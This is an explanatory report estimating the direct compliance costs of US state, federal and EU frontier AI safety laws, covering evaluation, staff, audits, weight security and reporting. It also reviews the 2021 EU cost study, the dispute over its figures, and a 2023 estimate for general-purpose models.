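# The direct costs of complying with frontier AI rules: evaluation, staff, audits, security and reporting

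## What frontier AI rules require and how compliance cost is counted

Frontier AI rules are laws that place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, and the U.S. Congress is considering a bill. The texts differ in detail but overlap heavily. They require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the trained model from theft, and report on this work to the public and a regulator. Some also require the developer to let outsiders check the work.

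The direct compliance cost of a rule is what regulated companies spend to meet its requirements. This spending covers five items: computing power for evaluations, safety and red-teaming staff, third-party audits, protection of model weights, and documentation and reporting. In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail or behave dangerously. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

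### Which companies the rules cover

American legislators define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many tasks. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months.

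Few companies can pay for training on this scale. The heavier duties also depend on a company's size, and in the three state laws they begin at $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that the Illinois law covers only a handful of developers today. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal bill, also spoke of a "handful of companies" in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. An industry average means little with so few companies, because the practices of one or two developers can change the total.

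### The FRONTIER Act, tier by tier

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, goes further than any of the state laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Rep. Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it on July 23, 2026. It sorts frontier developers into three tiers by gross revenue and spending on AI development, both of which include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The thresholds for a very large one are $5 billion and $10 billion.

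The thresholds apply to spending over 36 months, so a $10 billion threshold averages about $3.3 billion a year. Security and evaluation count as AI spending, so a company's compliance spending can help move it into a higher tier. Each tier includes all the duties of the tiers below it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a chemical,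 biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model. They must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred, and law enforcement within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

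**Large developers.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It also describes how the company uses third parties to check risks and safeguards, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Every three months, unless it agrees another schedule with the department, it must send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. It must also register annually and pay a fee.

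The company must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework and to assess its internal controls. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

The cost of these duties is hard to estimate because the House bill doesn't specify how many tests a developer must run, how large its safety team must be or what technical security standard it must meet. The developer makes commitments in its framework, and the law would then bind it to them. A more ambitious framework therefore costs the company more, both to carry out and to audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements could affect costs more than anything in the bill itself.

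**Very large developers**, the top tier, must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a federal license. While the auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, the IVO judges whether the promises and safeguards are good enough. Under the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after mitigation.

This work is continuous, and the IVO reports at least every six months. It can request unredacted records and access to staff and systems. After each report, the company has 14 days to describe its corrective actions in writing, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on them. The company must also file its own report with the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment. New information can trigger supplemental reports with shorter deadlines, and the Under Secretary may order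 an extra assessment at any time. The annual compliance audit continues alongside these reports.

The bill has not advanced beyond its referral to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's entry *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the text and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would raise compliance costs by expanding incident reporting and adding disclosure and audit duties that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop more advanced AI largely without human help. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, and the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, so a sponsor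 will probably have to reintroduce the measure.

### State laws and the European Union

Much of the federal bill repeats what states already require. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits.

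New York amended its December 2025 RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the act's safety disclosures and incident reports as similar to California's, with a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Incident reports are due within 72 hours.

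Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Gov. JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require an annual independent audit. According to Levi and colleagues, the Illinois auditor examines compliance with the whole Act, whereas the federal auditor would examine only compliance with the developer's framework. Company disclosure statements start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Legal commentators disagree about some other dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the whistleblower duties in 2027, while the National Law Review puts it in 2028.

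Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The federal bill, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on the same subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names all three statutes as targets. But under Trahan's November 19 outline, state laws that protect more than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The choice affects cost even if the federal duties stay the same, because if state laws survive, a developer might owe both a federal audit and an Illinois audit with a different scope.

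The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test, so it covers smaller models and companies. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, they must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

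In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter calls for a written framework, a report on each model, and in many cases evaluation by outside experts. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

### From duties to cost items

The cost items overlap. An audit takes up the company's own staff time, and an evaluation needs engineers as well as chips. To avoid double counting, the table lists each duty under the item where its main expense falls. Tiers are those in the FRONTIER Act unless the table names another law.

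| Duty | Who owes it | How often | Cost item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models against catastrophic-risk thresholds | Large | Each model | Evaluation compute |
| Red-team models, reduce risks, respond to incidents, run internal governance | Large | Continuous | Safety and red-teaming staff |
| Use third parties to check risks and safeguards | Large | As the framework provides | Third-party audits |
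| Annual compliance audit | Large | Yearly | Third-party audits |
| IVO assessment | Very large | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Third-party audits |
| Secure unreleased model weights | Large | Continuous | Protection of model weights |
| Transparency report | All | Each new or substantially modified model | Documentation and reporting |
| Critical safety incident report | All | Each incident | Documentation and reporting |
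| Write, publish and review the framework | Large | Once, then yearly review | Documentation and reporting |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months | Documentation and reporting |
| Registration and fee | Large | Yearly | Documentation and reporting |
| Written responses to the IVO and the government | Very large | Each assessment report | Documentation and reporting |
| Anonymous reporting channel for staff | Large developers in Illinois | Continuous | Documentation and reporting |
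| Training-data summary and copyright policy | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Each model; policy kept current | Documentation and reporting |

Documentation accounts for eight of the 14 rows, but the number of duties is a poor guide to cost, because a registration form and the defense of a data center against foreign intelligence services each take up one row. The items also differ in the type of evidence available. Agencies estimate paperwork in burden hours, auditors charge fees, and the research organization RAND grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale.

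### Counting the cost

Direct compliance cost covers the staff time, computing power, equipment and outside services that a company uses to meet its duties, plus any regulatory fees. It excludes delayed products, lost sales, benefits that users forgo, effects on competition, fines, and the government's own spending.

Some of these costs are one-off, such as drafting a first framework or building a secure facility, while others recur, such as the yearly audit. A company pays for its registration once a year, however many models it has, but it pays for a transparency report with every new model. Per-model costs therefore depend on how often the company releases models and on what counts as a "substantial modification" under the House bill. The bill leaves the exact criteria to later regulation, but new features or a new fine-tuning option can qualify if they call for a fresh risk assessment.

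The most important distinction is between the whole cost of an activity and the part that the rule causes. Developers tested their models and protected their weights before any law told them to. What a company would have spent without the rule is the baseline, which EU studies call business as usual. The incremental cost is the direct cost minus whatever the baseline already contains. For a single item, the yearly figure is:

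**Incremental cost = (hours × wage with overheads + purchases) × yearly frequency × (1 − share already done)**

The wage with overheads includes benefits, office space and management as well as salary. Purchases are what the company buys from outside, such as cloud computing or an auditor's services. The frequency is how many times a year the company performs the task. A one-off cost can be given a fractional frequency, so a document that lasts four years has a frequency of one quarter.

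As a hypothetical example, suppose a transparency report takes 400 hours at $120 an hour, or $48,000, plus $12,000 for outside legal review. Each report then costs $60,000, and three model releases a year bring the direct cost to $180,000. If the company would have done 70 percent of this work anyway, the incremental cost is the remaining 30 percent, or $54,000.

The result depends far more on the share of work already done than on the other factors. In the same invented case, 10 percent more hours would raise the incremental cost by 8 percent, to $58,320. Raising the share already done from 70 to 90 percent would cut the incremental cost by two thirds, to $18,000. Two analysts who agree on all the hours and prices can therefore publish figures that differ threefold because they assume different shares.

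The formula also treats work as either done or not done. A company may have run the right tests but kept records that no outside auditor would accept. If it has to repeat the tests, the share already done for that item is close to zero.

### Choosing the baseline

Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how American agencies should estimate the costs and benefits of regulations. The version in force dates from September 2003. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to reinstate it in place of a 2023 revision. It defines the baseline as the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. The agency should consider how the market is likely to develop, what other regulations apply and how far companies comply with them. The agency may assume that a world without the rule would resemble the present. If several baselines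 are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, the circular advises agencies to consider using more than one.

Circular A-4 governs agency regulations, not bills in Congress, so it would apply when the Under Secretary wrote the rules for frameworks and IVOs. Under the circular, if a regulation merely restates what a statute already requires, the agency should use a pre-statute baseline, meaning the world before Congress acted. Otherwise the cost of the duties in the FRONTIER Act could go uncounted, because the regulation would appear to add nothing to the statute and nobody would have estimated the cost of the statute itself.

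The cost attributed to a federal rule also depends on how the analyst treats state law. Compared with a world without frontier laws, the federal framework duty adds its full cost, minus what companies would spend voluntarily. Compared with the present, it adds little for a developer that already publishes a framework under SB 53. The annual audit is harder to classify because no state audit duty applies in December 2026, but Illinois's will from January 2028. An analyst who counts only state duties already in force will treat the federal audit as a new expense, while one who also counts enacted duties that have yet to take effect will treat most of it as money the company would have spent anyway. The second approach fits the circular's definition better, because the Illinois duty will take effect with or without a federal act. IVO assessment has no state counterpart, so most of its cost is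 incremental under either approach.

Voluntary commitments are a weaker baseline. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A company that keeps this promise will pay for some auditing whatever Congress does. But it can also stop, and it may have signed partly because it expected legislation. Subtracting the whole cost of voluntary audits assumes that every company would have continued them for as long as the rule lasts, when a legal duty matters most for the companies that would have stopped.

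OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, according to the policy reporter Rebecca Kern, quoted in Broadband Breakfast. Companies seldom help to write duties that they expect to find ruinous, so these two probably already do a large share of the required work. The share could be much lower at a developer that stayed out of the talks.

### A yardstick for size

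The result can be compared with one benchmark in federal law. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) states whether a bill's mandates would cost the private sector more than a set amount in a year. The threshold for 2026 is $214 million, according to CBO's estimate for a different AI bill, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Exceeding the threshold does not block a bill. CBO prepares these estimates mainly for bills that a committee has approved, and no committee has yet approved H.R. 9925.

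The $214 million is a total for all companies. If they shared it equally, each would pay about $43 million a year if there were five developers, or about $21 million if there were ten. A $43 million share would be 1.3 percent of annual AI spending for a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's very large tier ($3.3 billion a year) and 13 percent for one that only just qualifies as large ($333 million a year).

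CBO can count lost income as part of a mandate's cost, so its estimates are not exactly comparable with direct compliance cost. For H.R. 8283, lost income and profit made up the entire cost of the mandate.

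## The European Commission's 2021 cost study, item by item

Before proposing the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate what the law would cost companies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) priced each duty one activity at a time, so their figures show how much of the cost comes from a company's own staff, from outside assessors and from purchases.

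The study covers the 2021 proposal, whose main duties fell on "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education or border control. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the study is not about frontier models. But critics of the law, the British government and researchers who later studied large models all based their own estimates on its figures.

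### Pricing by the minute

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method for measuring administrative burdens. An analyst splits a duty into activities, such as reading the rule, checking data or holding a meeting, and assigns each a number of minutes based on its complexity. They adapted these times from a German government table. They multiplied the minutes by a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, then added the cost of any purchases and new staff the company would need. The results describe a normal year after companies have adjusted to the law, so they leave out most start-up costs.

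They also needed a typical AI system to price. Three commercial websites put the cost of a customized system at $100,000 to $300,000, and the researchers took the middle of that range, $200,000 or €170,000, as one "AI unit". A system that costs twice as much counts as two units and has twice the compliance cost. The total for the EU follows from the size of the market:

**Total cost = (value of the EU AI market ÷ €170,000) × cost per unit**

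The researchers considered the exact value of the unit unimportant. They asked industry experts to judge the costs against the same reference system, and they wanted a percentage of development cost that they could apply to the whole economy.

### The five requirements

The proposal had five sets of requirements for high-risk systems. The table gives the yearly cost of each for one AI unit, assuming the company does none of the work already.

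| Requirement | Staff hours | Staff time (€) | Added staff (€) | Purchases (€) | Total (€) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: check quality, protect personal data | 86 | 2,763 | – | – | 2,763 | 9% |
| Records: document how the system was built and tested | 37 | 1,190 | 3,200 | – | 4,390 | 15% |
| Information: explain capabilities and limits, answer queries | 113 | 3,627 | – | – | 3,627 | 12% |
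| Human oversight: monitor the system and intervene | 27 | 864 | 6,400 | 500 | 7,764 | 27% |
| Robustness and accuracy: test for errors and attacks | 79 | 2,533 | 3,200 | 5,000 | 10,733 | 37% |
| **All five** | **343** | **10,977** | **12,800** | **5,500** | **29,277** | **100%** |

The total is 17.2 percent of the €170,000 reference value. Robustness and human oversight account for 63 percent of the total, and the other 37 percent comes from the three requirements that consist mainly of paperwork and data checks.

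Added staff is the largest single input, at €12,800 or 44 percent of the total. This pays for 0.2 of a full-time employee: 0.05 of a data officer to manage records, 0.1 of a data scientist for human oversight and 0.05 of a data scientist for robustness. The figure is also one of the weakest in the study, because the researchers assumed these fractions, while they based the 343 hours of staff time on standard times for each activity. They wrote that human oversight was hard to fit into the standard tables because nobody knew what kind the law would require. If a company needed 0.4 of an employee instead of 0.2, the total would rise to €42,077, or 25 percent of the reference value.

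Wages affect the cost of both staff time and added staff, which together make up 81 percent of the total. Most of the experts at an October 2020 workshop said the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues kept the figure, arguing that the critics worked in the EU's richer economies. At twice the wage, the five requirements would cost €53,054, or 31 percent of the system's €170,000 cost. Higher wages would also make the system more expensive to build, so the true percentage would be lower.

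The €5,000 for security testing is low even by the study's own prices. Under this heading, Renda and colleagues listed penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, at €5,000 to €10,000. They also listed 30 hours of work by an external red team at about €200 an hour, which they recorded as €5,000 although it comes to €6,000. The total covers only one of these services at its lowest price. A company that bought both would pay €11,000 to €16,000.

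The €29,277 estimate excludes outside legal advice. The researchers found hourly fees of €250 to €1,600 but could not say how many hours a company would need. Many businesses told them that legal advice would be necessary for every requirement, because the rules had gaps and complex definitions and the industry had no established best practice. Businesses also often wanted advice on how to meet the new duties without breaking privacy law. Forty hours at the lowest rate would add €10,000, about a third of the estimate.

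### The outside check

Besides setting requirements, EU product law often calls for a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets them. For some products, an independent "notified body" has to carry it out. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of two types of notified-body assessment. In the simpler one, type examination, the notified body examines a single product.

The European Commission's 2021 cost study estimates the cost of an assessment at €23,000 per AI unit. The company spends 150 hours preparing a technical file, a figure taken from the documentation for a laptop, which costs €4,800 at the standard wage. The notified body then charges €18,200 for 16 hours of document review and 19 hours of testing, both at €400 an hour, and 14 hours of auditing at €300 an hour. The rows of the study's table add up to only €14,400, but the hours and rates give €18,200.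 If the AI is part of a product that already needs an assessment, some of the work overlaps and the total falls to €16,800.

The notified body's fee is 79 percent of the cost of the check. The notified body's 49 hours cost more than the 343 hours the company's own staff spend on all five requirements, because an outside assessor charges about ten times as much per hour. Together, the requirements and the check cost €52,277, or 31 percent of the reference value. The fee is the largest single input to that total at 35 percent, followed by the added staff at 24 percent.

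The hours are uncertain. They come from an interview with one experienced manager of regulations and standards, who said that a more complex system could easily take two or three times as long. The researchers checked the result against the cost of certification under other rules, where French and Dutch security certificates for IT products cost €25,000 to €40,000. They also averaged the costs of several kinds of product assessment, including €10,000 for testing, on the assumption that the company already owned its test facilities. The workshop experts expected testing to cost more than €10,000, at least in the first years, because the industry had no common procedures for testing AI. Testing costs in the underlying sources ranged from €100 to €1 million.

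The experts also doubted that companies could buy this service. In the medical device sector, notified bodies seldom or never do type examinations of software because they lack the expertise, cannot test software exhaustively, and fear legal liability for defects they miss. The €23,000 is therefore an estimate for a service that hardly existed. The problem has persisted. When the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act's timetable in its Digital Omnibus, it warned that missing standards and delays in designating assessment bodies risked significantly increasing compliance costs.

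### The quality management route

Alternatively, the notified body can audit the company's quality management system, which is its written procedures for meeting requirements and proving that it meets them. The notified body then reviews only the documents for each product. Setting up such a system is expensive, but each further product adds relatively little cost.

Most of the figures for this route come from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Of 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop, six considered the estimates the most realistic. The column headings in the study's table are swapped, so the higher figures appear under companies that already use a quality management system. The study's text gives those figures for companies without one, and the columns below follow the text.

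| One-off item | No system yet (€) | Existing system to upgrade (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality management system | 80,100–160,100 | 5,380 |
| Train staff | 1,600 | 1,070 |
| Document the quality management system | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Set up an information security management system | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Document the product | 10,000–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Outside audit of the quality management system | 32,550–65,100 | 32,550–65,100 |
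| Outside audit of the security system | 32,550 | 32,550 |
| Notified body's review of product documents | 3,000–7,500 | 3,000–7,500 |
| **Total** | **193,000–330,050** | **117,750–174,800** |

For a company without a quality management system, the upper figure includes €105,150 for outside audits and reviews, or 32 percent of the total. Building the system accounts for another 49 percent. A company that only has to upgrade its existing system has much less internal work but pays the outside assessors the same €105,150, which is 60 percent of its total.

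The yearly cost afterwards is €71,400. This consists of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee who maintains the system. The study's table includes both amounts for both kinds of company. But Renda and colleagues wrote that for a company with an existing system, the maintenance work is indistinguishable from business as usual. If so, the law adds only the €9,000 audit to that company's yearly costs.

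### The baseline discount and the high-risk share

The €29,277 figure is for companies that start from nothing. To estimate how much of the work companies already did, Renda and colleagues used an index of how heavily each sector relies on data. They reasoned that companies that handle a lot of data are used to data rules such as the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. They assumed that existing practice could save at most 50 percent of the cost, gave the IT sector the full 50 percent and gave the other sectors proportionally less. Transport has about 11 percent of the IT sector's data intensity, so its discount is 5.6 percent.

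The average discount across all sectors was 9 percent in 2020. The researchers assumed that other sectors would catch up with IT, and would do so quickly from 2023 onward, which raised the average to 36 percent by 2025. After this discount, the five requirements cost €18,629 per unit, or 11 percent of the reference value.

This is a rough substitute for a measured baseline. Data intensity measures how much data a sector handles, which has little to do with whether its companies test their systems against attacks or have a person oversee them. The researchers gave no evidence for the 50 percent limit either.

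The study also assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, while acknowledging that nobody knew the real share. Together, the two assumptions reduce the EU-wide cost of the requirements in 2025 from between €5.5 billion and €11.4 billion to between €347 million and €726 million. The ranges come from two forecasts of the AI market.

Adding conformity assessment doubles the upper estimate for 2025 to €1.45 billion. In 2020 the assessments would have made up 41 percent of the combined cost. Their share grows because the researchers lowered the estimated cost of meeting the requirements to account for existing practice, but made no such reduction for the assessments.

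### The €31 billion dispute

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. This figure made the Commission's study controversial, although it does not appear in the study. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favors industry.

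The number can be reproduced from the study's higher forecast of EU spending on AI, which adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025. Taking 17.2 percent of that gives €31.3 billion. This calculation treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes every company starts from nothing. CEPS objected to both assumptions in its September 2021 reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. The study's own corrections reduce the five-year cost to €2.4 billion. Counting only high-risk systems cuts the total by a factor of ten, and the discount for what companies already do accounts for the rest.

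Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent share was arbitrary and that up to 35 percent of the European economy, measured by value added, was in sectors the law covered. He was right that the 10 percent had no firm basis, but the proposal regulated only particular uses within a sector. In education, as CEPS pointed out, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, so most software in a school could fall outside it. Even Mueller's 35 percent share of €31 billion is only about €11 billion, which does not support the headline.

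The two sides also disagreed about the baseline. A Commission official argued that companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were true, the law would be unnecessary. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. A law can be necessary and still have a low average cost, because it adds little cost where companies already do the work and much more where they do not.

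The second disputed figure was €400,000, which Mueller gave as the most a small business would pay for one high-risk product. CEPS suggested that he had added the €330,000 for setting up a quality management system to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Renda and colleagues had done this sum themselves. For a company with 100 employees and no existing system, they put the first year at €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller's mistake was to apply it to a business with up to 50 employees. For a company with 50, the study's estimate is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it only needs to upgrade an existing system.

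Mueller also said that his figure included the cost of a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is true of the €400,000 but not of the €31 billion, which is based only on the 17 percent and so leaves out such a system. The €31 billion was still being cited after the debate ended, including in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an advocacy article written after 2024.

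### Why the Commission's own figure is lower

Mueller wrote that he had used the Commission's impact assessment, but his numbers came from the study behind it. The two documents need separate treatment because the Commission did not adopt all of the study's results. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson stress that the Commission interpreted some figures differently and excluded some categories of cost.

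The Commission put the cost of the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, less than a quarter of the €29,277. It first excluded human oversight, because this is mostly an operating cost for the customer who uses the system, and robustness, because a company that follows normal business practice already pays for it. That left €10,780 for training data, records and information. The Commission then assumed that companies would already be doing about a third of this work by 2025. It described the result as 4 to 5 percent of the €170,000 reference value, but €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5 to 4.1 percent of that value.

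The first step removes 63 percent of the original cost. It cuts all €5,000 for security testing and three quarters of the added staff, leaving mainly documentation and data checks. Moving oversight costs to the customer is reasonable if the aim is to count what AI suppliers pay. Removing robustness costs is harder to justify, because it assumes companies already do everything the law would require.

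The Commission also limited the outside check to certain groups, such as safety components of products that already need an assessment, and let other suppliers check their own systems. It put the cost of reviewing each product at €3,000 to €7,500, the price of a document review under the quality management route, instead of the €23,000 for a type examination. The impact assessment leaves out the cost of a quality management system. According to the article on ITIF's website, Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one and that including the cost would be misleading.

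The Commission expected the requirements to cost a total of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, assuming that 5 to 15 percent of systems were high-risk. This range overlaps with the study's €347 million to €726 million, even though the Commission's estimate per system is much lower. The Commission's upper limit assumes a larger share of high-risk systems, which offsets part of the difference.

### The British version

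The UK government commissioned its own estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) reuses the minutes, staff fractions and purchases of the EU study. It mainly changes the wage, to £30.35 an hour (about €34), which puts the cost of the five requirements at £26,345. Converted to euros, this is within about 1 percent of the EU figure. The consultants then halved the £26,345 to £13,173 because AI developers belong to the IT sector, for which Renda and colleagues had assumed the maximum discount. With the outside check, the cost per product is £33,906 for a small or medium-sized company and £28,252 for a large one.

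The British figures therefore do not independently confirm the EU's, but they do show that audits make up a large share of the total cost for a well-prepared company. Certification fees are 48 percent of the total for a smaller company and 45 percent for a large one, because the discount for existing practice does not apply to them. The consultants also noted that the EU study did not explain its assumption of a 10 percent high-risk share, so they made their own estimate sector by sector and got 8.08 percent of AI firms. But the government had supplied the risk level of each sector and the percentage for each level, so this result also rests on assumptions.

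### What carries over to frontier models

The study's method scales badly to a frontier developer. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's very large tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, equivalent to almost 16,700 AI units. By this method, the five requirements would cost it $574 million a year and take more than 3,300 additional employees. Renda and colleagues allowed seven minutes per unit for stating the provider's identity and contact details, which for this company would add up to more than 1,900 hours, or about a year of one employee's work.

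The error comes from treating every cost as proportional to the price of the system. A risk report on a model that costs 1,000 times as much to train may be longer, but not 1,000 times as long. Renda and colleagues did not always assume proportionality themselves. When they estimated quality management costs for smaller companies, they treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed regardless of the number of employees. Their percentages may work for a group of products that each cost around €170,000, but they cannot be scaled up to a frontier model.

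The study also omits some of the largest frontier costs, including computing power. For testing, it counts only staff time and a small amount of outside help, which may be enough for software that sorts job applications. But a frontier developer has to run its model through long series of tests for dangerous abilities, and each run uses expensive chips.

Security is the study's most obvious gap. It includes about €5,000 per system for security testing and, on the quality management route, €30,000 to set up an information security management system plus €32,550 to audit it. These sums pay for procedures and a basic check. Defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service requires changes to hardware, buildings and staff access, which the €30,000 was not meant to cover.

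The experts' objections to the wage and the testing costs are stronger for a frontier developer, which hires from a small, highly paid group of specialists and tests for risks that have no settled test procedure. Both objections suggest that the study's prices are too low for such a developer. However, proportional scaling produces far too many hours, so the combined estimate could be too high or too low.

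A developer that already has a safety framework, a test program and written procedures will save much of its internal cost, but it will still have to pay an outside assessor for a full review. This is true whatever the price of the AI system, as long as assessors mostly do not charge less when a company is well prepared, as the study assumes.

These estimates cannot yet be checked against experience, because the duties that Renda and colleagues priced have not begun to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The percentage does seem to depend heavily on the size of the system. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build the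 model, while the figure for the €170,000 system was 17 percent.

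## A 2023 estimate for general-purpose models by The Future Society

In a December 2023 memo, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated that compliance would cost between €0.8 million and €1.4 million per model for models far larger than the €170,000 system in the Commission's study. It divided the cost into internal evaluation, external evaluation and paperwork.

The memo was part of a political campaign. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission were about to settle the final text of the AI Act, and some proposals relied on self-regulation for general-purpose models. The Future Society wanted binding rules stricter than any then under negotiation, starting with models that took 10^24 operations to train, and it used the low cost of compliance as an argument for them.

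The group estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 draft, which it considered the most demanding version available. The article would have required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts and to maintain appropriate levels of safety, predictability and cybersecurity throughout each model's lifecycle. Developers would also have had to write technical documentation and run a quality management system.

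The EU did not adopt the article in that form. The Future Society found the highest percentage cost for a 10^24 model, which falls below the final Act's threshold for systemic risk and would not normally be subject to the Act's evaluation and security duties.

### The three items

The Future Society based its estimate on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organizations, and compliance costs in other industries. It described the results as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

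| Item | 10^24 FLOP model (€) | Share | 10^26 FLOP model (€) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 362,500 | 44% | 644,042 | 46% |
| External evaluation | 101,162 | 12% | 410,201 | 29% |
| Documentation and quality management | 360,000 | 44% | 360,000 | 25% |
| **Total** | **823,662** | **100%** | **1,414,243** | **100%** |
| Investment per model | 60.7 million | | 1,993 million | |
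| **Total as a percentage of investment** | **1.34%** | | **0.07%** | |

The published figure of 1.34 percent is slightly off. Dividing the total compliance cost by the investment gives 1.36 percent, and the result is 1.34 percent only if the compliance cost is first added to the investment. The 10^26 column was a projection, since the group knew of no model that large in 2023.

The Future Society's estimate for internal evaluation covers the pay of five people for three months. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year. The other two are red-teamers or research scientists on €424,906 a year, the highest salary the group found in an Anthropic job posting. The estimate keeps the same team for larger models but adds a third to the duration for every tenfold increase in training computation, so evaluating a model trained with 10^26 FLOP takes 5.33 months, or 2.2 person-years of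 work.

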